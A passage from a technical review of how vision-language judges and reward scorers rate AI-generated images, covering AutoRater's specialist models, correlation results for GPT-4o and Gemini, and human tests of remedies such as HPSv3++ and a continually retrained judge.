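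AutoRater, from *Vision Language Models Learn to Assess Images with Specialists* by Do, Yoon and colleagues, combines judges by giving GPT-4o the output of four specialist models, as text, before it judges an image. One describes the lighting, colour and composition, another measures how much of the image is distorted, a third (Q-SiT) scores quality, and a fourth lists the objects. This is meant to stop GPT-4o from overlooking visual detail, as it did when it overrated a blurred image that people had given 3.02 out of 5.

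The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings on AIGIQA-30K, a collection of rated generated images. Q-SiT alone reached 0.753.

| Judge | Alone | With all specialists | Average with Q-SiT if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.723 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.643 | 0.658 | 0.810 |

The last column is calculated from the individual correlations. GPT-4o with the specialists did better than either GPT-4o or Q-SiT alone, which suggests that their errors differ to some extent. Gemini barely improved. Even with Q-SiT as its only specialist, it reached 0.677, which is worse than Q-SiT alone. Do and colleagues observed that Gemini sometimes gave low ratings even when the specialists' reports were favourable. A weighted average computed outside the judge might work better than giving the judge another model's score, which it may ignore.

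The specialists hardly helped the judges compare pairs of images. On ImageReward's test pairs, they raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 57.7% to 58.0% and lowered Gemini's from 61.8% to 60.8%. Do and colleagues suggest this is because none of the specialists compares two images. More information can also lead the judge to a wrong verdict. In one example with edited photographs, a face-recognition tool corrected GPT-4o's verdict, but adding the other tools made it wrong again.

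These experiments don't measure how often a scorer and a prompted judge fail on the same pairs, which would be the most direct test. Using models from different developers doesn't ensure that their errors differ, since Bhatnagar found that two judges built on Qwen3 language models shared mistakes.

### Remedies tested with people

*HPSv3++* reports the most relevant human test of a trained generator. Its scorer accounts for how capable the generator is and how far training has progressed, so that it can keep separating good images from slightly better ones. The researchers trained one version of Qwen-Image on this scorer and another on HPSv3. Twelve people compared the two versions' images on 100 prompts and preferred those from the version trained on the new scorer 77.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the new scorer is a better training signal than HPSv3, but not that either version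 improved on the original Qwen-Image, which wasn't included in the comparison.

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) keeps training its judge to tell generated images from reference images while the generator trains, so the generator has no fixed scorer to exploit. In the paper's human test, twelve experts made 12,000 comparisons across four settings. They preferred the trained version of Stable Diffusion 3 to the original on aesthetics, quality and match to the prompt, and also preferred it to a version trained on PickScore.

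The other remedies have weaker human evidence or older images behind them.

| Remedy | Main problem it targets | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Pref-GRPO | over-optimising small score gaps | checks of Gemini's grading, not of the trained FLUX.1-dev |
| Artifact judge | distortions that scorers miss | labels on 202 pairs; GPT-4o rated the trained Janus-Pro |
| Weighted wordings | sensitivity to wording, overconfidence | existing choices in the HPS v2 test set |
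| AutoRater | overlooked visual detail | existing ratings in ImageReward and AIGIQA-30K |
| Distilled judge | cost, too many high grades | three annotators; training images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL and 3 |
| LLaVA-Reward | ties and slow written verdicts | existing labels in MJ-Bench and TIFA160 |

The last four could work just as well on newer images, but GPT-4o dropped to the scorers' level on MMRB2, so they are worth retesting first.
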